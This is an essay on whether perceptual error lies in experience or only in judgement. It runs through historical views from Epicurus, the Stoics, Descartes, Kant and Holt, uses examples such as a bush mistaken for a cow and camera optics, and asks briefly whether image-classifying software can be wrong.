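# Does Perceptual Error Require Judgement? Illusion, Assertion and Belief in Minds and Machines

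## A bush taken for a cow: the question and the terms

A perceptual error occurs when someone perceives the world and gets it wrong. For example, a straight stick looks bent where it enters the water, or someone mistakes a stranger across the street for a friend. Philosophers have disagreed for centuries about whether the error lies in the experience itself or only in the judgement that the perceiver goes on to make. The question now also arises for machines that sort camera images into cows, bushes and pedestrians, and engineers talk about these machines' errors as readily as people talk about each other's.

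At dusk, a walker crossing a field sees a bush by the far hedge and takes its dark, rounded shape for a cow lying down. At the same moment, a camera on a tripod beside the walker photographs the bush. The walker puts the dog on its lead and goes the long way round. The next morning the walker will admit to a mistake, but few people would say that the camera made one.

So the walker seems to have something that the camera lacks. It could be an act of judgement, in which the walker concluded that a cow was there. It could be an experience that was itself inaccurate. Or it could be a system in the walker's head that has the function of telling cows from bushes and gave the wrong result this time.

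### The stages of the episode

It helps to slow the episode down.

1. Light from the bush reaches the walker's eye.
2. Something by the hedge looks a certain way to the walker.
3. The walker takes it to be a cow.
4. The walker comes to believe that a cow is lying by the hedge.
5. The walker acts, with the lead and the detour.

These stages may all happen within a second, and some philosophers would merge two of them or deny that one exists, but each is worth naming. *Reception* is the causal registering of a stimulus. Both the walker and the camera do this, since the camera's sensor registers light just as a retina does. *Appearance* is how things look to a perceiver, whether or not the perceiver accepts that they are so.

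Something can look a certain way to a person who does not believe it is that way. The two lines in the Müller-Lyer figure are equal in length, but one has inward-pointing arrows at its ends and the other has outward-pointing ones. The lines look unequal even to someone who has just measured them. Kant gives an older example in *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), where an astronomer cannot stop the moon from looking larger as it rises, though he knows that it is no larger. Similarly, a bush may still look like a cow at dusk to the walker who planted it, though he does not believe there is a cow. A person can also believe something when nothing appears to them that way. A totally deaf person who reads in a friend's letter that music is playing next door may believe it without any experience of music.

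The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemology of Perception* distinguishes three kinds of seeing that fit the middle of the list. Someone daydreaming while walking down a busy street must see the bus stops and litter bins, because they steer around them, but they don't notice that a bus stop is blue. This is "simple seeing", and a wasp may be capable of it. "Seeing as" and "seeing that" both require concepts. Seeing as can be mistaken, but seeing that cannot, because a person can see that it is raining only if it is raining. In these terms, the walker saw the bush and saw it as a cow, but did not see that it was a cow.

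*Judgement* is settling that something is so. Whether it has to be voluntary or conscious is part of the dispute, and the walker probably never deliberated. Some writers propose a separate step, *assent*, in which a perceiver accepts an appearance as true but could have declined to. *Assertion* is putting something forward as true, as the walker does by saying "There's a cow over there". The critical realists, a group of American philosophers who worked out a theory of knowledge between 1916 and 1920, extended that word to perceiving itself. *Critical Realism* (Bode, 1922) explains their doctrine that a perceiver directly affirms some character of an outer reality, which they called an "essence". A critical realist would therefore say that the walker had asserted something about the bush before speaking.

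At which of the five stages does something false first exist? Nothing at the first stage is false, because the light travelled from the bush to the retina as the laws of optics require. The detour at the fifth stage may be pointless, but it is hardly untrue. Everyone agrees that the belief at the fourth stage is false. The dispute is over whether the look of the bush, or the taking of it for a cow, was already false.

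### What it takes to be wrong

A state can be wrong only if it is about something and represents that thing as being some way. Philosophers call being about something *intentionality*. The word "cow" on a farmer's map is about cows only because people read it that way, so its intentionality is *derived*. If the walker's belief is about the thing by the hedge without anyone having to interpret the belief, its intentionality is *original*.

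A state's *content* is how it represents the world as being. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Contents of Perception* notes that most philosophers who write about the contents of perception use the word as in the contents of a newspaper, meaning the information its stories convey, rather than the contents of a bucket, meaning whatever is inside it. Content of this sort has an *accuracy condition*, which is how the world must be for the content to be correct. For the walker's belief, the condition is that a cow is lying by the hedge. *Misrepresentation* occurs when the world fails to meet a state's accuracy condition.

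The same entry notes, however, that hopes and desires have contents that can be true or false, although a hope is not itself true or false. A farmer who hopes that the lost cow is by the hedge makes no mistake if only a bush is there. So showing that an experience has the content *a cow is there* is not enough to show that the experience can be wrong. Anyone who thinks it can be wrong must also hold that it resembles a belief rather than a hope in this respect.

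### Four things called error

Ordinary speech uses "error" for at least four things, and it is easy to argue about one of them with evidence about another.

The crudest is *malfunction*, a breakdown in the perceiver or the device. A walker who has not slept for two nights may see animals in every hedge. In *Whither naïve realism?*, Byrne and Green (2023) mention illusions produced by drugs or lack of sleep but set them aside, because the illusions that philosophers argue about do not depend on anything being broken. Healthy visual systems produce the Müller-Lyer effect, and the walker who took a bush for a cow had eyes that were working as well as human eyes do at dusk. A malfunction also does not guarantee a mistake, since the sleepless walker might see a real cow and take it for a cow.

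A *misleading appearance* tends to cause a false judgement without itself being false. The Stanford entry uses a neighbour's car as an example. You see the car in the driveway and conclude that the neighbour is at home, but the neighbour has gone out on foot. The car misled you, but no one would call it inaccurate. Perhaps the look of the bush misled the walker in the same way.

Or perhaps the walker's experience misrepresented the bush. The entry treats this as a further claim that needs its own support, and finds some in our intuitions about cases. If a red fish looks blue to you, many people would say that your experience is inaccurate, and that it would have been accurate had the fish been blue. Nobody has that intuition about the car. The entry counts such intuitions as a *prima facie* case that experiences have accuracy conditions. They support little more than that, since a philosopher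 who rejects the conclusion can still try to explain them away.

*False belief*, finally, does not need perception. If a farmer says there is a cow behind a wall and there is none, a walker who trusts the farmer forms a false belief without any visual error. A false belief is also a misrepresentation, because it has an accuracy condition that the world fails to meet. The question is therefore whether any misrepresentation occurs in perception before the perceiver has judged anything, which is narrower than whether perception involves misrepresentation.

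### The wrong kind, the wrong feature, or nothing there

Philosophers usually sort experiences into three kinds, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Perception* (2005) defines as follows. In a veridical experience, a person perceives an ordinary object and it appears as it is. In an illusion, the person perceives an object but it appears other than it is. In a hallucination, it seems to the person exactly as if they were perceiving an object, but they perceive no such object. Crane and French (2016), in *The problem of perception*, add that neither illusion nor hallucination has to deceive anyone. For example, a white wall can look yellow in yellow light to a person who knows it is white.

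The standard examples of illusion concern features. Millar's *Naïve Realism and Illusion* (2015) uses the Müller-Lyer lines, a circular object that looks elliptical through a hidden distorting lens, and a white wall that looks red under a spotlight. In each case the viewer misperceives one property (length, shape or colour) but perceives much else about the object correctly. The walker's mistake instead concerns what *kind* of thing is by the hedge. The walker could make it while seeing every feature correctly, since the bush really is dark, low and rounded.

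By the letter of the definition, the bush gives rise to an illusion, since it appears to be a cow and is not one. Byrne and Green give a reason for caution. A cheap watch may look expensive, but that need not make it a visual illusion. Even philosophers who think that vision represents the world can say that it represents only a cluster of simpler properties typical of expensive watches, and that the idea of expense comes from elsewhere. On a parallel account, the walker's vision correctly represented a dark, rounded mass about the size of a cow, and the walker added the idea that it was a cow.

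Other philosophers think visual experience represents more than colour, shape and the like. Susanna Siegel defends this position, which she calls the Rich Content View. In one of her examples, which Charles Travis takes up in *Siegel's Contents*, a person's visual experience might represent John Malkovich as walking by with a small dog in his arms. If experience can represent that, it can also represent a cow.

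The bush and the bent-looking stick are therefore not interchangeable as evidence. A philosopher could consistently hold that the experience of the stick is inaccurate, because vision represents a bend that is not there, and that the experience of the bush is accurate, because vision does not represent anything as a cow. Real cases also mix the two types of error. Millar notes that people perceive distance well at close range and in systematically distorted ways farther off, so a walker may misplace a bush across a field and see it as larger than it is. These errors about the bush's features may then contribute to an error about its kind, when the walker takes it for a cow.

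If the field were empty and a feverish walker hallucinated a cow in it, there would be no bush to be wrong about. A theory on which error consists in affirming the wrong character of an object would then have to find an object for the affirmation. The hallucinations in philosophical arguments are idealised. Crane and French describe them as merely possible events that the subject could not tell from genuine perception, and that need not resemble what illness or drugs actually produce.

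### Three views of where falsity enters

The *judgement thesis* is the claim that nothing in perception is false until someone makes a judgement. Kant's version, which later writers often repeat, is that the senses do not err, because they do not judge at all. On this view, the bush at most misled the walker, and nothing was false until the walker judged the bush to be a cow.

On the *perceptual-content view*, experience has its own accuracy conditions and can be wrong before the perceiver makes any judgement. The walker who planted the bush could then have an inaccurate experience and a true belief at the same time, provided that experience can represent something as a cow. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the conception of content behind this view dominates recent philosophical work on perception.

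The *function view* ties error to what a system is for. A system with the function of telling cows from bushes misrepresents when a bush puts it into the state meant for cows. This may happen in creatures or devices that do nothing worth calling judgement. The function might come from evolution, learning or a designer.

The second and third views are compatible, because a function could be what gives an experience its accuracy conditions. Those who hold the judgement thesis disagree about perceptual *success*. Millar points out that someone who regards experiences as raw sensations will attribute success, as well as error, to judgement. Naïve realists, who hold that experience puts a perceiver in direct contact with objects and their properties, attribute success to experience and only error to judgement.

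The choice among these views affects whether a machine can be in error. If error requires judgement, a system that only receives input, such as the camera on the tripod, cannot be wrong. Software connected to the camera to count cattle might count the bush at dusk. On the judgement thesis, this is the machine's mistake only if the software judges, which depends on what judging and believing require. If it does not judge, the farmer who trusts the count makes the first mistake. The perceptual-content view is a claim about experiences, so it applies to the software only if the software has experiences or the view can be extended to perceptual states without them. The function view applies most easily, since someone trained the software to pick out cows. But that function came from the people who wanted their cattle counted, so one can fairly ask whether the error is the machine's own or only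 a failure to do what they wanted.

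## What a camera does and whether it can be wrong

The American psychologist and philosopher Edwin Holt used cameras to defend realism, the view that the world we perceive does not depend on our minds. His idealist opponents, who held that reality is in some way mental, argued from illusion. If a person sees something that is not there, they said, the act of seeing must have produced it, so at least in that case the thing seen is mental. Holt replied in *The Place of Illusory Experience in a Realistic World* (1912) that ordinary physical devices do the same things that the idealists found remarkable in the eye.

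### Does the camera lie?

The idealists' favourite example was double vision. If you gently press one eyeball out of place with both eyes open, you see two of everything. Holt points out that this depends on having two working eyes, since it fails for anyone who closes one eye or is blind in one, however active their mind may be. A stereoscopic camera, which takes two pictures through lenses set side by side, also "sees double" when it photographs a single object. Holt asks whether the camera lies, and whether one of its images is illusory because there is only one object. If not, he sees no reason to call the second image in human vision illusory either.

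Holt treats other spatial errors the same way. A roughly cast lens distorts its object just as an astigmatic eye does. When a person's eyes converge sharply and one then closes, near objects look smaller and closer than usual. Holt compares this to a machine that carves shoe lasts, the wooden forms on which shoemakers build shoes, because an operator can adjust it to copy a model at a smaller size.

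Perception can also be wrong about time, since an astronomer may see a star that stopped existing long ago. Some idealists inferred from this lag that what we see must belong to the mind. But a photographic plate exposed to the same starlight also records the star as it was, and the plate has no mind.

For errors of quality, such as brightness and warmth, Holt describes someone walking down a dark street past a lighted window. The street beyond looks darker than before, although the night has not changed. A photographic plate carried past the window also loses sensitivity and responds less to the faint light beyond it. Holt also uses the old example of a bowl of water that feels cold to one hand and hot to the other. He says that if one thermometer is heated and another chilled, the heated one will record that the bowl is cold and the chilled one that it is hot.

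The thermometers are a weaker parallel than the cameras. In the bowl, the heated thermometer's column falls and the chilled one's rises, but both soon settle at the same number. The heated thermometer records "cold" only if someone takes a falling column as a sign of cold and ignores the scale. Holt's wording also fits poorly with his later claim that images make no statements, because a thermometer that records *that* the bowl is cold seems to be making one.

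Holt's argument still works against its target, because doubling, delay and distortion all occur in systems without minds, so finding them in vision is not evidence of anything mental. But the argument leaves open whether vision also does something that lenses and plates do not, just as a clerk can misread a page and a photocopier cannot, even if both leave out the last line.

### The stick and the moon

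A straight stick looks bent where it enters water because light changes direction at the surface. When you look straight down at a point at depth *d*, the rays that reach your eye leave the point at small angles to the vertical. By the law of refraction, each ray's angle in the air is about *n* times its angle in the water, where *n* is the water's refractive index. If you trace the rays in the air straight back, they meet at a depth of *d*/*n*, which is about 30 cm for a point 40 cm down when *n* = 1.33.

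A camera receives the same rays. Suppose the lens is 1 m above the water and a coin lies 40 cm below the surface. The photographer has to focus at about 1.3 m to get a sharp picture, although the coin is 1.4 m away. The coin's image is also about 8 per cent larger than it would be if the tank were empty.

The stick looks bent for the same reason. Every point under the water looks shallower than it is, and the difference grows with depth. The part in the air looks to be where it is, so someone looking down at a slant sees a corner at the surface. A photograph taken from the same position also shows a corner, and you could measure its angle with a protractor.

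Holt says little about the stick himself, but he quotes the philosopher Samuel Alexander, who thought there was an illusion only if we denied that the bent and straight appearances belonged to the same stick under different conditions. Holt agrees that both belong to it, since we always perceive an object in relation to other things. A psychologist who signs his blog posts Andrew goes further in a 2010 post about Holt. On his reading, the look of the stick in air and its look in water are equally true experiences, and the only people in error are psychologists who fail to notice that the conditions have changed.

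Favela and Chemero reach a similar position through ecological psychology, which grew out of James Gibson's work and studies perception as the activity of an animal moving around its environment. They recommend that realists stop using the words "veridical" and "illusion" in their traditional senses. A person with healthy eyes will see the half-submerged stick as bent every time, but can pull it out and see that it looks straight. A gannet, a seabird that hunts fish, would not see the stick as bent, because its eyes can adjust for refraction at the surface. Byrne and Green argue that the leading attempts by today's naïve realists to explain away such apparent errors have failed.

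A camera records the same apparent bend in the stick that we see, but it does not record every illusion. If you photograph the Müller-Lyer figure and measure the two lines on the print with a ruler, they are equal. If you photograph the moon near the horizon and again overhead with the same lens, the two discs are practically the same size. In both cases the image that enters the eye is accurate, and the lines or moons look unequal because of how the visual system processes it.

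This is a problem for Holt, who says that spatial illusions have an "invariable parallel" in strictly physical systems. A camera does not supply that parallel for the Müller-Lyer lines. He would need a device that takes in the picture and outputs a length for each line. An engineer might well build one that outputs unequal lengths for equal lines, but we could then compare its output with the actual lengths and find it wrong. That makes it a poor example of a physical system in which nothing is in error. Holt could rightly insist that the device is still only a physical system, but the parallel would then support the claim that error needs no mind, rather than the claim that a distorted image involves no error.

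### Images assert nothing

Some of Holt's opponents granted that a distorted image is harmless in itself, but said the problem begins when the image "asserts itself" to be the real object. In a section called "Images Assert Nothing", Holt replies that an image or sensation simply exists and is neither true nor false. If someone asserts that it is real or that it matches some object, he says, that assertion is a second item in the mind, a proposition, and only the proposition can be true or false.

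He takes the distinction from logic, where a proposition such as "the bush is a cow" is either true or false but a term such as "the bush" is neither. An image and a proposition about it can be in the mind together, and the proposition may be subconscious, so people easily confuse the two and mistakenly attribute the proposition's claim to the image.

Holt calls images "contents", but only in the bucket sense. He denies that an image refers to its object or means it. On his view the image is literally a part of the object, which is why a photographer can say that she has caught your exact expression. This amounts to denying that images have accuracy conditions. The falsity therefore lay in a proposition that accompanied the look of the bush at dusk, such as that a cow was by the hedge, and not in the look itself. Holt's position is close to the judgement thesis, but he requires only that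 a proposition be present in the mind and does not say that the walker must have settled on it. The critical realists replied that error lies in what the perceiver affirms of the object.

Optics gives one reason to think that images assert nothing. A bush 1.5 m tall at a distance of 50 m and a bush 3 m tall at 100 m each have a height equal to 3 per cent of their distance, so a camera with a 50 mm lens gives both an image 1.5 mm high. A model bush 15 cm tall would do the same from 5 m away. The outline fits all three, so it gives no basis for saying that the photograph asserts one particular size and distance. A viewer chooses between them, perhaps from knowing how tall bushes in that field usually grow. Similarly, a straight stick in water and a suitably bent stick in air can produce the same outline, and a viewer who forgets about the water will choose the wrong one.

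Favela and Chemero discuss the same ambiguity with arrows, since a small arrow nearby and a large one far away can cast identical images on the retina. They accept that a snapshot may not be enough to tell which arrow is there, but deny that perception works from snapshots. People move, and when they do, near things shift against the background more than distant things. If the walker steps one metre to the side, a bush 50 m away will shift against the far horizon by about 1.1 degrees, and one 100 m away by about 0.6 degrees. Two photographs taken a metre apart contain the same information. A stereoscopic camera uses the same effect over a much shorter distance, so its second image helps in working out how far away things are.

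The ambiguity also proves less than Holt needs. It shows that a single image does not represent size and distance separately, but someone who thinks images have accuracy conditions can propose a weaker condition. Perhaps the photograph represents only that something in a certain direction has a height equal to 3 per cent of its distance, which is true of both bushes.

The photograph's pattern of light and dark is not enough to make it represent even that. A damp patch on a wall might happen to have the same pattern, and no one would call the patch accurate or inaccurate about a bush. We treat the photograph differently because light from the bush produced it and because people make and use photographs as records. If their use as records is what matters, the photograph's intentionality is derived, like that of the word "cow" on the farmer's map. But the walker's visual experience could still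 have an accuracy condition of its own, since an experience can guide someone across a field without anyone first adopting it as a record.

### Faults and mistakes

People talk about camera errors when, for example, the shutter sticks or a crack in the lens puts a white line across every picture. In *Error and Truth*, the American philosopher Josiah Royce distinguishes practical errors of this general sort from false opinions. A marksman who misses or a musician who plays a false note may have misjudged something, but poor training or a lapse of attention can produce the same result without any false opinion. The cracked lens is also a practical failure, because the camera no longer does what its owner wants, and a camera can fail in this way without having any opinions.

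An instrument can also give a false reading when nothing is wrong with it. Suppose the lens above the tank has a distance scale. When the coin is in sharp focus, the scale reads about 1.3 m, and anyone who takes that as the distance to the coin is off by 10 cm. The lens is working as it should, but its maker calibrated the scale for air.

Favela and Chemero make a related distinction between two reasons a person might not see a distant building clearly. In fog, a person with healthy eyes cannot see it clearly because the light that reaches them does not carry enough information. On a fine day, a short-sighted person cannot see it clearly because their eyes do not pick up the information that is there. Favela and Chemero put "fault" in quotation marks when they say whose it is, and add that in neither case does a representation fail to match the world. Similarly, fog over the field or grease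 on the lens may blur a camera's picture. Knowing the cause is useful because cleaning the lens will help only if the cause is grease, but identifying the cause does not show that the picture is false.

A camera that is working perfectly can still take a misleading photograph. If the farmer shows a neighbour the picture of the bush at dusk and the neighbour says, "You've left a cow out", the neighbour is mistaken. Nobody has altered the picture, and the farmer, who planted the bush, isn't fooled by it. The picture is a misleading appearance of the same kind as the car in the driveway.

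The *camera* would be mistaken only if it took the bush for a cow, which requires a state that can be accurate or inaccurate. A camera that only records light has no such state. Its sensor holds one pattern of values for the bush and would have held another for a cow, and neither pattern would be an error.

### When the camera adds a label

Some cameras print the date in the corner of each picture. If the owner sets the clock a day behind, a photograph taken on 13 June will carry the date 12 June, which is a false statement about when it was taken. So a device that nobody would credit with judgement can print a falsehood. But the date's intentionality is derived, and the owner made the mistake.

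Suppose the farmer adds software that prints "cow" under any dark, rounded shape of about the right size, and it mislabels the bush. By Holt's division the image still asserts nothing, but the label has the form of a proposition about what the camera photographed. It specifies one of the many scenes that would fit the image, and that scene is the wrong one. The label also depends on the picture, unlike the date or a sticker reading "cow" on the back of the camera, because the software would have printed nothing under a fence post.

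The label "cow" is false if it means that a cow is there, but it may be true if it means only that the picture resembles pictures people have labelled "cow", because the bush at dusk does resemble some of them. The printed word is the same either way. The farmer's use of it favours the first meaning, since the farmer wants to count cattle, but that again makes the label's meaning depend on a person. On the function view, the label might be false even if nobody reads it, though whether the error would be the classifier's own is a further question.

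### Error as contradiction

Holt must still explain what makes a proposition erroneous, and he answers that all errors are cases of contradiction or contrariety. A person encounters error when they have experienced that A is B and also that the same A is not B. For example, the walker would encounter error if they returned the next morning and found a bush where there had seemed to be a cow.

Holt wants to explain error without supporting the idea that the mind is a separate realm, so he argues that contradiction is common in the physical world too. No object is both round and square, and nobody can imagine one, but contradictory propositions can exist side by side. His example is two waves that approach each other along a line. When they meet, the law of one requires a certain particle to move up, and the law of the other requires it to move down. If the waves are equally strong, the particle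 stays where it is. Holt regards the two laws as contradicting each other, just as two thoughts may.

Physicists would instead say that each law gives the displacement one wave contributes, and that the particle's actual displacement is the sum of the two. No law implies that the particle will move up regardless of what else acts on it, so none is false when the particle stays still. Holt expects a reply like this and says that a further law about the combined result does not remove the original conflict. But that is true only if the original laws were unconditional claims about the particle, and when stated carefully, they are not.

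The account has a more serious problem with ordinary false beliefs. Suppose the walker never crosses the field again and believes for the rest of his life that a cow was lying by the hedge. His belief is false, even though none of his experiences or other beliefs ever conflicts with it.

Holt could reply that the contradictory proposition exists even if the walker never thinks of it, because he holds that every proposition, true or false, has a place in what he calls the universe of being. So "no cow was by the hedge" contradicts the walker's belief. But by this reasoning true beliefs would be errors too, since each of them also has a contradictory. If the walker had believed that a bush was by the hedge, "no bush was by the hedge" would have contradicted him in the same way. To find out which proposition in each pair is false, we have to look at what was by the hedge, and then the error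 consists in a mismatch between the belief and the world.

Contradiction does not always involve error either. A walker who stops at the gate and wonders whether the shape is a cow has two contradictory propositions in mind but accepts neither, so he has not yet made a mistake. Holt describes error as the *entertainment* of contradictory propositions, but this is too weak, because a person can entertain a proposition without believing it.

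Andrew's post quotes a more plausible-sounding version of the idea from Heft (2001), who says that the problem in an illusion is a lack of coherence within perceptual experience rather than a failure to correspond to the world. You can discover the illusion by exploring, as when you touch a picture that seems to move and feel no motion. This describes well how people discover illusions, but as an account of what an illusion is, it has the same difficulty as Holt's, since a person may never explore far enough. One reader of the post objected that in the size-weight illusion, where objects of identical weight feel different, handling the objects doesn't reveal the illusion and you need scales to discover it. The objects weighed the same before anyone used the scales, so the illusion existed before anyone discovered it.

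According to the encyclopedia entry *Holt, Edwin Bissell (1873–1946)*, Holt later confessed that his neutral monism, the view that mind and matter consist of the same neutral elements, had led him to write a mistaken book. His comparisons with cameras do not depend on that view, because they require only that physical devices double, delay and distort. The claim that an image is literally part of its object depends on it much more.

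The contradiction account gives odd results when applied to the farmer's camera. If two programs processed the same picture and one printed "cow" while the other printed "no cow", their outputs would conflict in exactly the way Holt describes. He would still not call this an error, because he reserves that word for contradictions in a person's consciousness, but he admits that this is true merely by definition. With only one program, there would be no conflict, even if it printed "cow" and the farmer went out to bring the animal in and found a bush.

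## The argument that only judgement can be false

Holt attributed falsity to propositions rather than to images, and philosophers had defended similar distinctions since antiquity. Epicurus held that every perception is true and that people go wrong only in the opinions they add to it. Descartes attributed error to the will, and Kant to the influence of the senses on the understanding. The Stoics treated assent as a separate step, but they allowed that an impression could be false before anyone assented to it.

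### Epicurus on true perceptions and false opinions

According to Morel's *Epicurean Epistemology*, the Epicureans' foremost claim about knowledge was that sensation is the first test of truth, which they took to mean that sensation is always true. Epicurus, who taught in Athens around 300 BC, thought that objects constantly give off thin films, or "images", and that we see an object when its images reach our eyes. On this account, a square tower looks round from far away because the air wears down the corners of its images as they travel. The images are small and round when they arrive, so the perception is accurate about what reached the eye. The mistake is to suppose that the tower itself is round. The sceptic Sextus Empiricus, summarising Epicurus, compares this to hearing a gong faintly from a distance, which nobody calls mishearing.

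The Roman poet Lucretius, a follower of Epicurus, says that the eyes see where there is light and shade, but reason has to work out whether the shadow here is the same one that was over there a moment ago. He tells his readers not to charge the eyes with "a fault which belongs to the mind" (Long and Sedley's translation, in *The Hellenistic philosophers*). Epicurus said the same even of Orestes, who in Greek myth saw the snake-haired Furies when no one else did. On his account, stray images of women and snakes had combined in the air and reached Orestes, whose only mistake was to think that they came from solid bodies. A walker who hallucinated a cow in an empty field would likewise have seen something real, a drifting image of a cow.

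Epicurus had another argument, which does not depend on images. If some perceptions were true and others false, we would need a way to tell them apart, and he thought there could be none. We cannot use reason to refute the senses, because reason gets its concepts from them. We cannot use touch to refute sight, because sight detects colours and their outlines while touch detects bodies. Two perceptions by the same sense have equal authority. He also thought it self-defeating to call all perceptions false, so he concluded that all of them are true. But the argument shows at most that we could never identify a false perception, and there might be false perceptions that we cannot identify.

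The meaning of "true" here is also unclear. Long and Sedley explain it by comparing perception to photography. A small, blurred photograph of Socrates in the distance does not conflict with a large, clear one taken close up, because each accurately records the light that reached the lens. We trust cameras because they are purely mechanical and cannot interpret anything. Holt concluded from similar facts that images are neither true nor false, whereas Epicurus concluded that all of them are true.

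The difference matters, because a perception that is true by matching the images that arrive would be false if it failed to match them. Long and Sedley list ways this could happen, such as the eye distorting the incoming images or adding something to them. Epicurus's position therefore depends on a factual claim that vision never does this, and the Müller-Lyer figure is evidence that it does. He could say that the apparent inequality of the lines is an added opinion, but the lines still look unequal to people who believe they are equal.

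His account fits the example of the bush better. The Epicureans noted that nobody could ask whether something is a horse or a cow without first having a *preconception* of each, a general notion built up from remembered examples. The walker saw a dark, rounded shape and added the opinion that it was a cow. The Epicureans advised people to treat such an opinion as provisional until they had a closer view, for example when judging whether a distant figure was Plato.

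### The Stoics on assent

The Roman author Gellius, in *Noctes Atticae* (translated in 1927), describes a rough crossing to Brundisium during which a Stoic philosopher turned as pale as everyone else. When the sea was calm, Gellius asked him why, and the philosopher took out a book by Epictetus. Epictetus writes that impressions are "neither voluntary nor controlled by the will", but that assent to them is voluntary. A sudden crash makes even a wise man turn pale before he can think. The wise man then declines to assent to the impression that something dreadful is happening, while the fool assents. Similarly, the walker who planted the bush might start at the sight of it and then walk on.

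Diogenes Laertius, in *Vitae philosophorum*, quotes a survey of philosophers by Diocles of Magnesia, who reports the same order in Stoic teaching, with the impression first and thought after it. But the Stoics thought an impression could be false before anyone assented to it. In the passage Gellius read, the wise man is frightened by "a false appearance". As Hankinson explains in *Stoic epistemology*, they divided impressions into those that are "cataleptic", which grasp their object, and those that are not. Cicero, in *Academica* (translated in 1933), reports the definition given by Zeno, the school's founder, that a cataleptic impression comes from its object in a form it could not have had if it had come from anything else. One of Cicero's speakers defends this definition by asking how anyone could be certain of something from an impression that might have had the same form even if it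 were false. That question makes sense only if impressions can be false.

The walker's impression of a cow at dusk fails Zeno's test, because a bush and a cow can produce exactly similar impressions. A Stoic would say that the impression was false but that the walker was mistaken only on assenting to it. Likewise, a hypothesis can be false when nobody has accepted it and so nobody is mistaken. The Stoics therefore agree with the judgement thesis that a person is in error only once they judge, but they hold that something false can exist before then.

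### Descartes on the will

Descartes needed to explain how people could make mistakes if a good God had designed their minds. According to Patterson's *Descartes on the Errors of the Senses*, he answers in the Fourth Meditation that judging takes two faculties. The intellect supplies ideas, and the will affirms or denies them. People go wrong when they affirm something they do not perceive clearly, although "the perception of the intellect should always precede the determination of the will". Since they could have withheld judgement, the fault is theirs and not God's.

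Critics put the case of the stick in water to him and said that touch corrects an error made by sight. Descartes replied by distinguishing three grades of sensation:

1. Objects stimulate the sense organs, nerves and brain.
2. This immediately produces colours, sounds, pains and the like in the mind.
3. The person makes judgements about external things, as they have done since childhood.

Descartes says of the first two grades of sensory response that "no falsity can occur in them". In his view, when people say that a stick in water appears bent, they mean that it appears in a way that would lead a child to judge it bent. Adults make this judgement so quickly and habitually that they don't notice it, and so they attribute it to their eyes.

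Descartes allowed exceptions. A person who has lost a foot may feel pain in it, and a person with dropsy, a build-up of fluid in the body, may feel thirsty when drinking would do harm. These feelings belong to the second grade and are involuntary, so misuse of the will cannot explain them. Descartes calls the thirst a "true error of nature". In his view, God paired each motion in the brain with the sensation that is most often useful to a healthy body, but the same motion occasionally has an unusual cause. This is close to the function view, because the pain misleads by signalling damage to a foot that is not there. Patterson suggests that Descartes may have left such cases out of his reply about the stick because his critics had asked only about senses in good working order.

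### Kant on sensibility and understanding

Kant agrees that the senses do not err, "not because they always judge rightly but because they ...". He thinks that both truth and error are found only in judgement, which makes him closer to Holt than to Epicurus.

He then has to explain where error comes from, because he thinks the understanding, which does the judging, would never go wrong if it followed only its own laws. He attributes error to the unnoticed influence of the senses on the understanding. He compares the understanding to a moving body that would continue in a straight line but veers off when a second force acts on it. He adds that in the supposed deceptions of the senses, people have often inferred something and are so used to the inference that they think they perceived it directly. On this account, the walker inferred a cow from a dark shape and thought he had simply seen one.

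Kant supports the claim that the senses cannot err by saying that no natural force can depart from its own laws unless something else interferes. But a faulty calculator that gives 5 as the sum of 2 and 2 still obeys the laws of physics. If the senses had a standard of correctness, they too could fall short of it without breaking any law of nature. Kant's case therefore depends on the claim that the senses make no judgements.

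Kant's example of the moon also fits awkwardly with his theory. He says that illusion exists only in judgement, but that the rising moon looks larger even to an astronomer who "is not deceived by this illusion". The astronomer judges correctly, so by the theory there should be no illusion. Perhaps Kant means that an illusion is whatever inclines us to judge falsely, whether or not we do. The moon's appearance would then be misleading but not false.

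### The argument in steps

These philosophers disagree about a good deal, but the judgement thesis can draw on all of them for an argument that begins like this:

1. A state can be false only if it puts something forward as so.
2. Reception puts nothing forward as so.
3. Therefore, reception is never false.

The conclusion follows, but nobody disputes it. The judgement thesis also covers the look of the bush, so it needs two more steps:

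4. Appearance puts nothing forward as so either.
5. Therefore, nothing in perception is false until the perceiver judges.

Hardly anyone rejects premise 2, so the dispute is about premises 1 and 4. The Stoics reject premise 1, at least if assent is what puts an impression forward, because they think an impression can be false without assent. Supporters of the function view also reject it, because they think a state can be false by failing to perform its function. Some defenders of the perceptual-content view would reject it too, because they think having an accuracy condition is enough for falsity. For example, a map that shows a bridge in the wrong place is inaccurate even when nobody is using it, although one could reply that the mapmaker put that location forward as correct.

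Other defenders of that view accept premise 1 and reject premise 4. They think an experience resembles a belief rather than a hope, so when the stick looks bent, the experience itself presents the stick as bent. The critical realists also deny that perceiving is neutral, because they think that perceiving something is already affirming that it has a certain character. J. L. Austin and Charles Travis, however, defend premise 4, arguing that looks at most mislead us.

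Epicurus accepts the conclusion about the senses but cannot use premise 1 to reach it. He thinks a sensation can be true just by matching what arrives at the senses, without putting anything forward. If so, a mismatch should be enough to make it false.

### Four meanings of "active"

The traditional reason for accepting premise 4 is that putting something forward is an act, whereas appearances happen to us. Epicurus says that sensation cannot start itself or add anything to what it receives. Descartes contrasts involuntary sensations with free judgements. But "active" has at least four meanings, and the argument has a different result with each.

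Epictetus and Descartes have *voluntary* acts in mind, which a person could have withheld. The astronomer cannot stop the moon from looking large, so in this sense its look puts nothing forward, as premise 4 requires. But the walker may have been just as unable to avoid taking the bush for a cow. If only voluntary acts put something forward, the walker's belief put nothing forward and so, by premise 1, was not false, although everyone agrees that it was.

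An act might instead be anything the subject does, whether or not they could help it. People laugh at jokes involuntarily, but laughing is still something they do, unlike growing hair. On this definition snap judgements count as acts, but so does much of perception, since the walker peers at the hedge and moves his head to see better. Peering is not true or false, so an act need not put anything forward as true. If the defender replies that putting something forward at least requires an act, we need some way to tell whether taking the bush for a cow was something the walker did or something that happened in his visual system.

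For Kant, the understanding is active because it *uses concepts and follows rules*, securing "the unity of appearances by means of rules". The walker needed the concept of a cow to take the bush for one, so in this sense of "active" the mistake about the bush belongs to judgement. The case of the stick remains unsettled, because a stick might look bent to an animal that has no concept of being bent. A walker who only wonders whether the shape is a cow also uses the concept, but without putting anything forward. And if seeing something *as* a cow is a kind of seeing that requires concepts, then some seeing is already active in Kant's sense.

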